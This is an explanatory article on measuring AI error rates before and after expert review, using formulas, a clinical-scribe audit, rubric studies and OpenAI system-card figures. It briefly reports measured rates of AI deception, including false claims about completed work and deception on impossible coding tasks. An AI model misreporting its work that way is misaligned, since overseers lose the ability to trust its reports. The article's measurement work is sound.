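# Measuring residual error in AI outputs after expert review and filtering

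## Three error rates and how they are related

AI systems draft clinical notes, legal filings and computer code, and a person often checks the draft before anyone acts on it. Three error rates are easy to confuse in this kind of work. The raw error rate is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before anyone has checked, corrected or discarded them. The perceived error rate is the share of outputs that users believe, rightly or not, to be wrong. The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong after review. People who ask how reliable a system is in practice usually want to know the residual rate. A test score helps estimate the raw rate and a user survey helps estimate the perceived rate, but estimating the residual rate from either also requires information about the reviewers.

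In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt published formulas for "average outgoing quality", the quality of goods after inspection, when inspectors pass some bad items and reject some good ones. They worked through nine policies for rectifying what inspection finds. The same arithmetic applies to AI outputs, where the error rate after review also depends on what happens to the rejected outputs.

### One batch from generation to use

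This section uses a batch of 1,000 outputs as an example. An output may be a claim, a reference, a document or a whole task, and every rate below is a share of whichever unit the evaluator chose. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as wrong. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in notes written by AI medical scribes, and the share of notes flagged went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. For now, we assume a fixed standard and a correct verdict on every output, though in practice the reference labels also contain errors.

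Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, so the raw error rate, e, is 10%. Reviewers read all 1,000 and reject the ones they think are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs they reject. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs they reject. With d = 80% and f = 5%, they reject 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

That makes 125 flagged outputs. If the organisation discards them, the other 875 go into use, and 20 of those are wrong. The residual error rate is 20/875, or 2.3%. The yield, meaning the share of all outputs that are used, is 87.5%.

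In general:

share flagged as wrong = ed + (1 − e)f

yield = 1 − share flagged

residual rate = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction counts the wrong outputs that reviewers missed. The bottom counts everything they accepted, wrong and right. (In the language of medical testing, the residual rate is the share of people with a clean test result who have the disease anyway.)

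The formula is easier to read in odds, that is, wrong outputs per correct one:

residual odds = raw odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

So review multiplies the odds of error by a factor that depends only on the reviewers. In the example, the factor is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If reviewers reject correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones, the factor is 1, and review discards outputs without lowering the error rate.

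Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, reach the same identity for language models that score their own answers, where the lowest-scoring answers are held back for review and the rest are released. The error rate among the released answers equals the raw rate times the share of errors missed, divided by the share released. In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.875, or 2.3% again. This version is convenient because an organisation's records already contain the share released. Once the raw rate and the flagged share are fixed, the catch rate determines the residual rate, so improvements in the two are not separate evidence.

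Residual rates can also differ because people use different denominators. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, uses an "escape rate", which is missed errors as a share of all drafts. On the numbers above, the escape rate is 20/1,000, or 2.0%, while the share of accepted outputs with missed errors is 2.3%. The gap grows as reviewers reject more drafts.

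The perceived error rate depends on who the users are. If the reviewers are also the users, and they reject exactly the outputs they believe to be wrong, the perceived rate is the flagged share, 12.5%. This is higher than the raw rate of 10% because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses. If the users are other people who see only the 875 accepted outputs, their perceived rate has to be measured separately.

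### What happens when the system improves

Call the system above System A, and compare it with a hypothetical System B that has a raw error rate of 2%. Suppose reviewers catch only 30% of System B's errors and wrongly reject 1% of its correct outputs. The lower catch rate is an assumption, though there is evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare, which a later section discusses.

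| Per 1,000 outputs | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong and rejected | 80 | 6 |
| Correct but rejected | 45 | about 10 |
| Accepted | 875 | about 984 |
| Accepted and wrong | 20 | 14 |
| Raw error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Share flagged as wrong | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Residual error rate | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The raw rate falls fivefold and the flagged share about eightfold, but the residual rate falls only from 2.3% to 1.4%. System B therefore looks far better to reviewers but is only a modest improvement for people who rely on the outputs that pass review. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors, System B's residual rate would be 0.4%, so the improvement is modest almost entirely because of the assumed drop in the catch rate.

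The perceived rate was above the raw rate for System A but is below it for System B, because System B's 14 misses outnumber its 10 or so false alarms.

The rates can move in opposite directions. If a third system has a raw error rate of 4% and the same reviewers as System B, the reviewers flag 2.2% of its outputs and miss 28 errors in every 1,000 outputs, for a residual rate of 2.9%. Compared with System A, its raw rate is less than half as high and its flagged share is lower by a factor of nearly six, but its residual rate is higher. As long as reviewers are at least as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, the residual rate cannot exceed the raw rate. Under that condition, a new system whose raw rate is below the old system's residual rate will also have a lower residual rate. System B narrowly meets this test, with a raw rate of 2% against System A's residual rate of 2.3%.

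One reason the catch rate might fall, even when reviewers are as careful as before, is a change in the mix of errors. Suppose 80 of System A's 100 errors are blatant and reviewers catch them all, while the other 20 are subtle and reviewers miss them all. If the developers remove every blatant error and no subtle one, the raw rate drops to 2%, the catch rate drops to zero, and the same 20 errors still reach use.

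Another reason is that checking takes time. Lijo models a worker who searches a draft for a defect and stops when another minute of searching is expected to prevent less than a minute's worth of harm. If the worker knows the system's true error rate, the escape rate settles at a fixed threshold, which is the mean time to find a defect divided by the difference between the time a missed defect takes to clean up later and the time a repair takes now. With Lijo's illustrative figures (5 minutes to find a defect, 10 to repair it, 600 to clean up after a missed one), the threshold is about 0.85%. Raw rates of 10% and 2% lead to the same escape rate, so the better system only saves checking time. The escape rate improves only when the raw rate falls below the threshold, and the worker then stops checking altogether. Lijo shows that the escape rate stays exactly constant only under the assumed shape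 of the search, and that under other shapes it is approximately constant or drifts. Even so, a sensible reviewer may use a better system to finish sooner instead of letting fewer defects through.

In this model, the worker's perceived error rate determines how hard the worker looks for errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking short financial briefs of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave 3%, the reviewer mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment was small, used one model with the costs written into its instructions, and is not evidence about people, but it shows how a perceived rate that is too low can raise the residual rate even when the raw rate does not change.

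As Gulati and Wunder point out, the same gain in catching errors lowers the residual rate more where errors are common. Raising the catch rate by ten points, with the flagged share unchanged, would lower System A's residual rate by 1.1 points but System B's by only 0.2. It is therefore a mistake to rank two review teams by how much each lowered the residual rate if they worked on different systems.

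The second is volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers institutions that face more AI-written submissions than they can review. It gives the number of undetected errors as volume × raw rate × (1 − catch rate), and notes that institutions see only the detected errors, volume × raw rate × catch rate. Moving from System A to System B reduces detected errors from 80 to 6, but undetected errors only from 20 to 14. If the organisation also produces 50% more because the system is better, undetected errors rise to 21, more than before the upgrade. For a hospital or a court, the number of undetected errors may matter more than any of the percentages.

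### When reviewers correct instead of discarding

Reviewers often repair a bad draft and send it on. Everything then goes into use, so the yield is 100% and the residual rate is a share of the whole batch. Two new quantities come in. Repair success, c, is the share of caught errors that end up properly fixed. The rate of new errors, i, is the share of originally correct outputs that review turns into wrong ones. The residual rate is then

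e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)i

A wrong output is corrected only if a reviewer catches it and the repair works, which happens with probability dc. The second term adds the correct outputs that become wrong during review. If reviewers edit only the outputs they reject, the rate at which this happens, i, cannot exceed the false-rejection rate.

Some errors that are caught still don't get fixed, so *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) models detection and correction separately. The study simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An AI tool flags possible mistakes in a caseworker's decision, and an experienced reviewer looks at each flag before the money goes out. The simulation assumes that the tool has an 80% chance of flagging an error that is visible in the file, and that human review has an 80% chance of getting a real flagged error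 corrected. Together they remove 64% of the visible errors. Although the two 80% figures are assumed rather than measured, they illustrate how much imperfect correction matters. With d = 80%, c = 80% and System A's raw rate, the formula gives a residual rate of 3.6%, compared with 2.0% if every caught error were fixed. If review also spoils one correct output in 200, the residual rate is about 4%.

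Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured all of these quantities, with AI models in every role. One model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers, and the solver revised whatever a reviewer rejected. The last column below follows from Tanveer's final accuracies. The two columns on discarding are calculated from the same counts, for the case where rejected answers are dropped instead of revised.

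| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Yield if rejects are discarded | Residual rate if rejects are discarded | Residual rate after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model as the solver | 85% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 42% |
| Mid-tier model from another developer | 56% | 2% | 72% | 29% | 36% |
| Weak model | 4% | 0% | 98% | 47% | 48% |

The ranking of the top two reviewers depends on whether rejected answers are discarded or revised. If they are discarded, the solver's own model leaves the lower residual error, but more than half of the answers are lost. If they are revised, the mid-tier model does better, because 12 of its 27 catches led to a correct answer, against 9 of 41 for self-review, and because self-review also turned three right answers wrong. The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers is not statistically significant, and Tanveer counted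 the 16% of the mid-tier model's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, which can only lower its catch rate. Still, the counts show that nobody can tell which reviewer is best from the catch rate alone, or even from d and f together, without knowing what happens to rejected answers.

### Who counts as a competent reviewer

A residual rate describes a particular system combined with particular reviewers. It is useful as evidence about ordinary careful use only if those reviewers were competent, meaning that they could apply the review standard correctly to this kind of output given the relevant sources and enough time. The blog post *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* has a good practical test for code: an experienced programmer who could in principle have written the program should find its errors fairly easily, and a non-programmer should not be generating safety-critical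 code at all.

A job title does not show that a reviewer is competent in this sense. A senior lawyer may be a poor judge of a filing under another state's law, and a good one may have ten minutes for a job that takes two hours. Naito observes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, presupposes people who can detect and address anomalies, however much output arrives. Some reviewers are not competent and cannot become so in time. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, finds that litigants without a lawyer can face the same duty as attorneys to review AI-assisted filings, although they are the least able to verify them. A residual rate measured with attorneys as reviewers would be a poor estimate of the rate in those litigants' filings.

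An evaluator should fix the reviewers' qualifications, access to sources and time allowed before measuring d and f, and accept the results, however bad. If the evaluator instead defines "competent" as "catches most errors", a low residual rate follows from the definition.

Even a competent reviewer has trouble with errors of omission, where the output leaves out something needed. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the output shows what is missing. This seems slightly too strong, since a specialist who knows the leading case will notice that a brief fails to cite it, but it is right for facts buried in a long record. If 25 of System A's 100 wrong outputs were wrong only because they omitted such facts, reviewers who saw only the output could not get the catch rate above 75%, however skilled they were. With errors of commission,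 where the output states something false, the reviewer at least has a statement to check.

### What benchmark scores and user satisfaction leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. At best it estimates e, and Williams notes that the result carries over to a real matter only if the matter's task, scale and type of document fall inside the benchmark's range. It does not estimate d or f. If the raw rate is 2%, the residual rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2% (no benefit from review), depending on the reviewers and on how visible the errors are.

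A more accurate system can be harder to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial document work through four models and calculated how much of the output a person would have to inspect to keep residual errors to 1% of the extracted elements. Models asked only to do the task were 96.2% accurate, and models that also had to cite their sources and state their confidence were 94.8% accurate. The plain outputs included nothing to show a reviewer where to look, so all of them needed inspection. For the others, inspecting 49% was enough, and the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. The study was small, and it calculated these shares without observing people doing the reviewing. An earlier paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), showed that a classifier trained purely for accuracy can produce worse results with a human overseer than a less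 accurate classifier does.

User satisfaction fails for a different reason. Users can be unhappy only about the errors they notice, and the residual rate consists of errors that somebody missed. Satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. In user studies of a computer-using agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but with no meaningful gain in accuracy. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein complains that developers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

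Williams warns that a high share of outputs accepted unchanged may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer, although this measure looks more objective than a survey. Under the formulas, two systems with similar acceptance shares can have very different residual rates. System B, with its raw rate of 2%, has 98.4% of its outputs accepted and a residual rate of 1.4%. If a lenient reviewer catches only a fifth of System A's errors and never rejects a correct output, System A, with its raw rate of 10%, has 98% of its outputs accepted and a residual rate of 8.2%.

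## Deciding what counts as an error

The formulas above work only if someone can sort outputs into right and wrong. An evaluator first has to decide what to count (claims, facts or whole documents), what rule defines an error, how to grade seriousness, whether to count omissions, and whose judgement to treat as correct. The raw, perceived and residual rates are comparable only if these decisions are the same for all three.

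### An audit of three AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then signs. *One note in three*, an audit from August 2026, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of UK primary-care doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient encounters, and 40 were scenarios the auditors wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes (one scribe wrote two per consultation). No clinician edited the notes, so the audit measures raw error.

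In the discovery step, an AI model, Claude Opus 5, went through each note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. In the refutation step, two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript and were told to reject each candidate if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when the two disagreed. This left 618 candidates, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one. Some were serious, such as the physical examinations that two of the scribes recorded for telephone consultations.

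The auditors then tested how much the count depended on the instruction. They reran Claude Opus 5 on 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidates, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The strict instruction had listed grounds for rejection, such as paraphrase, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance, and made rejection the default in case of doubt. Under the lenient one, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

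| Who reviewed the candidates | Instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for splits | strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the accepted share of candidate findings from 9.3% to 79.0%, which explains the jump from 28% to 97% of notes mentioned earlier. Neither end of that range is the true rate. The lenient review kept all 134 findings that the strict panel had kept and added 889, so the two standards differ mainly in their threshold for an error. For text filed under the wrong heading, for example, the panel accepted 4.3% of the candidates and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. The second row shows that GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus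 5 under the same strict instruction, so a written standard doesn't determine the error rate unless the evaluator also specifies who applies it.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates had survived. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a second sample. Because these samples are small, the true share of genuine errors could be as low as 77% in the first and 76% in the second. The clinicians also judged 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine errors. This suggests that their standard was closer to the lenient one, and that 31.3% is towards the low end of what clinicians would count. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the auditors had not mixed in any deliberately baseless findings, so the clinicians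 may simply have agreed with whatever had been flagged.

The audit also can't count errors that no discovery pass proposed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter dropped. Employees of Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, ran the audit. They used none of the company's products in it and released their prompts and findings, but Composo benefits if buyers worry about error rates and how to measure them.

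If a hospital applied the lenient instruction to draft notes and the strict one to signed notes, on these figures it would report a fall from 97% of notes with errors to 28%, even if its clinicians had signed every draft without reading it. Reviewers' scores would also depend on the standard. A reviewer who flagged exactly the 1,023 candidates that pass the lenient standard would have no false alarms under that standard and 889 under the panel's.

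A useful review standard therefore has to include rulings on borderline cases, such as inferences and missing context. *One note in three* cites a study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026) in which the flagged share of the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences counted as supported. The scribes in the audit had no patient records, and some invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have supplied. Without those two classes of finding, the 31.3% figure falls to 24.8%.

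### Claims, documents and clusters

Suppose a system writes documents of 40 items each and 0.5% of the items are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a document has none is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82%. The same system therefore has an error rate of 0.5% if we count wrong items and about 18% if we count documents with at least one error.

Errors often cluster, because a scribe that transcribes a drug name incorrectly may repeat the mistake throughout the note. In 1,000 such documents there are 40,000 items and 200 errors. If the errors are independent, they affect about 182 documents. If each affected document contains four, they affect only 50, or 5%. The share of documents affected could be as low as 0.5%, if every item in five documents is wrong, or as high as 20%, if no document has two errors. Evaluators can't work out the document rate from the item rate alone,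 so they should record how many errors each document contains.

Distinct errors can be hard to count. In the scribe audit, several discovery passes often found the same mistake, so the auditors grouped findings that a single correction would fix and estimated that the 618 findings were about 265 distinct errors. Grouping by similarity of description instead gave between 352 and 529. If errors were independent, 265 errors in 565 notes would affect about 37% of notes, somewhat more than the 31% observed. The same calculation with all 618 findings predicts 67%, which would make errors seem far more clustered than they are.

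The best unit is usually the one that people act on. If reviewers accept or reject whole documents, the residual rate should be the share of documents that contain an error. If they correct individual claims, a rate per claim is more informative. Reporting both is worthwhile because either can mislead on its own. At an error rate of 0.5% per claim, a 100-claim document has a 39% chance of containing an error, so a system that writes longer documents will have a higher rate per document even if its claims are just as accurate. Padding the output with obvious truths lowers the rate per claim without removing any errors.

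Comparisons between users' estimates of the error rate and the actual rate also have to use the same unit. If users of the 40-item system think that one document in ten contains an error, they are too trusting, because the actual document rate is 18%. Comparing their estimate with the 0.5% item rate would make them seem far too suspicious.

### Things left out

An error rate per claim covers only the claims in the output, so it leaves out omissions. To count omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the output should have included. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribe platforms and graded the notes against lists of key clinical elements that two clinical experts had prepared. On average, 26.3% of the elements were missing or wrong. Omissions made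 up 76.3% of the errors, and the rest were errors of commission or partially correct elements.

In *One note in three*, omissions were only 23.1% of the verified findings, probably more because of how errors were counted than because of how often the scribes left things out. The panel accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A reviewer can check a fabrication against the transcript, but deciding whether a fact belonged in the note takes judgement, and under the strict instruction the panel rejected candidates by default when in doubt. The auditors also checked 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looks only at the medication list would miss an allergy recorded under social history, so the standard should specify whether a fact in the wrong place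 counts as present.

Comparisons also need the same denominator. Omissions can make up a larger share of errors because they became more common or because other errors became rarer. When the auditors calculated the share of notes instead, they found that 15.4% contained a verified omission. They compare this with a pilot study by Taylor and colleagues (2026), in which physicians reviewing their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18%. The two figures are close, but the methods were so different that the similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

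It seems best to report errors of commission and omissions separately, the first as a share of the claims made and the second as a share of the facts required. Reviewers find omissions harder to catch, and a combined rate would hide that.

### Grading severity

An error count is of limited use to a hospital if it treats a wrong appointment time and a wrong dose as equal. Anderson and colleagues had two clinicians score each error from 0 to 4 for potential harm, using a scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Cases averaged 16.4 errors, of which 3.0 scored 2 or more, meaning potential for moderate to severe harm. The only error that scored 4 was in a case of pneumonia with sepsis. The doctor had planned immediate admission and intravenous antibiotics, but the note recorded both as things to consider.

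The two clinicians first scored two cases and discussed their differences until they agreed. For the other twelve, they resolved any gap of two points or more and then averaged their scores. They report 98.1% agreement, counting any two scores within one point of each other as agreement. On a five-point scale, two people picking scores at random would agree this closely about half the time. A 1 and a 2 count as agreement even though they fall on opposite sides of the line for moderate harm. It would be more informative to report how often both raters placed an error on the same side of that line.

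*One note in three* graded severity on three levels, the highest of which, "critical", covers errors that would plausibly change clinical action or safety. Of 617 graded findings, 476 were critical, partly because earlier steps had removed most of the trivial candidates. When the two clinicians graded the findings they had upheld, they matched the original grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one level away. However, the physician author's four disagreements were all upward and the independent clinician's three were all downward. With so few cases this may be chance, but a hospital that had one of them grade the drafts and the other grade the signed notes might see severity change only because the grader changed.

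Evaluators should decide whether something is an error before they grade its severity, and should calculate error rates separately for each severity level. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, 10 of them critical, and reviewers remove 80 minor errors. The total falls by 80%, but all 10 critical errors remain.

### Where the reference labels come from

An evaluator scores an output by comparing it with a reference label, the judgement treated as correct. The label may come from a source document, an expert, or a scoring guide written in advance, and any of these can be wrong. In the scribe audit, the physician author rejected only one of the surviving findings, which concerned a passage marked as uncertain in the transcript.

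Label errors distort the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. The formula for the share of outputs that reviewers flag also applies to the evaluator's checker. Suppose the checker spots 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs. If the true error rate is 10%, the checker will report 10.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the checker will report 2.9%. A checker who is accurate enough to measure the raw error rate could therefore report a residual rate nearly three times the true one.

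Rubrics, which list criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor" and assign points to each, fail in a different way. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a medical error. They took a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had a second model insert one error into each answer. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. They then scored the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric and grader.

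On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win (chance would be 50%). On HealthBench Professional, the result was close to chance, perhaps in part because its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. On HealthBench, the original won most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although every clinician who reviewed examples thought they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

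A rubric usually detects an error only if one of its criteria mentions the fact the error altered, and nobody can list every fact that might be wrong. The experiment used inserted errors, which may differ from the ones models make by themselves, and the original answers may also have contained errors. But it shows that an answer can score high on a rubric and still contain a dangerous mistake, so one minus a rubric score is not an error rate. Overall quality ratings have a similar problem. The notes in Anderson and colleagues' study averaged 36 out of 45 on a standard quality scale, even though about a quarter of the key elements were missing or wrong.

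Farrow and colleagues also tried to catch what the rubrics missed. With an added criterion for fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented studies, but it often flagged real studies too, especially ones published after its training data ended. In another test, they took 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties and checked each claim in the answers against search results. This flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those were real mistakes. Such tools are useful for listing suspected errors, but an expert should check the flags before they are counted in the error rate.

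### When experts disagree

Expert judgement is often the best reference available, but experts often disagree. *One note in three* cites a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in clinical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, whether an inserted error could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors. They answered yes 80.3% of the time and agreed on 81 errors (69%), barely more than the 68% expected if both had said yes at random 80.3% of the time.

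The average combines two groups of errors with very different rates of agreement. Nine kinds of error involved a plainly wrong or missing fact or instruction, and reviewers agreed on 84% of these. The other four kinds added to a claim or made it sound more certain, and reviewers agreed on only 36%. In one case, the altered answer attached an invented study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's management, while a doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent. Neither doubted that the study was invented, so they would have agreed if asked only whether the answer contained something false. This is a good reason to ask separately whether something is false and whether it matters.

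If experts disagree about a fact when scoring an output, they should check the source or ask a third expert. If they disagree about what the standard means, the evaluator should amend the standard and rescore every output with it. Otherwise the early and late parts of the sample, or the raw and residual error rates, will be based on different rules.

Some disagreements will survive both steps, and the error count then depends heavily on the rule for combining verdicts. In the scribe audit, the two strict models disagreed on 812 of the 5,898 candidates. Counting only the candidates that both accepted would have given 423 errors, and counting those that either accepted would have given 1,235. The third model's casting vote produced the headline figure of 618. Of the 117 errors that Farrow and colleagues inserted, both reviewers thought 76 (65%) could change care, and at least one thought so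 for 112 (96%).

An evaluator can report the lower and upper figures alongside the main one. This requires keeping each expert's first verdict from before any discussion, because recording only the final consensus makes the labels look more certain than they were. The report should also include the raw agreement and the share of yes answers, since chance-corrected statistics are unstable when nearly everyone says yes. For the nine plainer kinds of error, Farrow and colleagues found 84% raw agreement but a chance-corrected figure of 0.29, with an interval from about zero to 0.57. Disputed items should stay in the sample, because without them the error rate would cover only easy cases.

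## Measuring the raw error rate

Once an evaluator has chosen the unit of count, the review standard and the source of reference labels, the remaining work in measuring the raw error rate is mostly sampling. The evaluator defines which requests the rate should cover, draws a random sample of them, and runs each one through the system, keeping every output. The evaluator then scores the outputs against the reference labels and reports the share that are wrong, with an uncertainty interval.

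### Drawing the sample

The population includes both the requests and the settings under which the system answers them. A hospital measuring errors in discharge summaries would draw from its own recent discharges and use the same model, prompt and tools as its doctors. Developers often test under other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on the models behind ChatGPT, reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover most usage, and capability tests run at the highest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* claims that responses with errors had become 30% less common, based on tests with maximum reasoning effort and a search tool. Someone who uses the model at lower effort and without search may see a different rate.

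The sample has to include outputs that people later threw away, so an archive of finished documents is unsuitable. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and users delete 50 of those before saving, the archive contains 50 errors in 950 documents, an error rate of 5.3% instead of the raw 10%. An evaluator can avoid this by logging each output as the system produces it, or by rerunning a sample of past requests.

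OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes the second approach. The company sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 rewrite the final reply, and automatically labelled the results for disallowed content. It also put GPT-5.5 through the same process and compared the simulated rates with the real ones, a check worth copying. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, or 1.5 in a second set of categories that included fabricated facts. However, the sample excluded conversations that contained images and those from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If doctors and lawyers refuse this permission more often than other people, their requests are underrepresented, and a larger sample would not correct this.

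Evaluators sometimes oversample rare but dangerous requests, which is fine if they then weight the results by how common each kind of request is. Suppose 5% of requests concern drug doses and have an error rate of 20%, while the rest have an error rate of 4%. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each would give 12%.

The same request can also produce different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates. Repeat runs show whether a system fails occasionally on many requests or every time on a few, but they add less precision than new requests do. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 requests five times each and 10% of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the outputs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 8.1% to 11.9%. If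 the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, the outputs give only as much precision as 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 333, independent ones, and the interval is about 6.8% to 13.2%.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that its intervals for capability tests can be too narrow because they reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but not all of the variation between problems. A simple remedy is to average the runs for each request and calculate the interval from the spread of those averages.

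### Benchmarks, everyday traffic and hard sets

Requests can come from a benchmark, from representative production traffic (what people ask the system), or from a set chosen for its difficulty. This choice can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking with an older model, o3, on several kinds of request. On open-ended questions from two public benchmarks, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, its share of incorrect claims was 2.8 times lower. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers was 46% for o3 and 40% for gpt-5-thinking, both without web access.

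The traffic result is the relevant one for ChatGPT users. Benchmarks are still useful because everyone can run the same questions, many of which have known answers. But they are better for comparing systems under fixed conditions than for estimating an everyday error rate.

Hard sets make it possible to detect differences between models with fewer outputs. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 ordinary outputs contains about ten errors, too few to tell whether a new model is slightly better. A hard set of the same size with an error rate of 30% contains about 300. However, there is no fixed way to convert a rate on a hard set into an everyday rate. For a test of social bias, OpenAI assumes that its prompts are ten times harder than normal traffic and divides the score by ten. Its figures on deception, which includes fabricated facts and false claims about completed work, show that the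 ratio can change from one model to the next. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rate in production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while the rate on an adversarial set fell from 11.8% to 5.4%. The adversarial rate was therefore 1.5 times the production rate for the first model and 3.4 times for the second. On a set of impossible coding tasks, deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, though OpenAI considers part of that rise benign.

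A hard set built from one model's failures also makes other models look better by comparison. Two models with the same error rate in ordinary use will usually fail on different inputs, and the set contains only inputs that the first model failed on.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

In OpenAI's August 2025 test on ChatGPT traffic, the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for errors. The table gives the results from OpenAI's chart, followed by those Aigazine, a news site, reported from a similar chart in December 2025.

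| Published | Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

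In the August figures, the first column of percentages counts both minor and major errors. The second counts only major ones, so gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% may understate the share of its responses that contain any error. The model averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about one incorrect claim for every three responses. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Depending on how errors cluster, the true share could be anywhere from 4.8% to about 34%.

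GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests, and its error rates per claim and per response moved in opposite directions. It seems unlikely that the model itself changed in this way. If the later grader split responses into more claims, or the later prompts called for longer answers, the rate per claim would tend to fall and the rate per response to rise. The two measurements of GPT-5 Thinking differ by more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking do within the December test, so a single trend line through the table would be wrong. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

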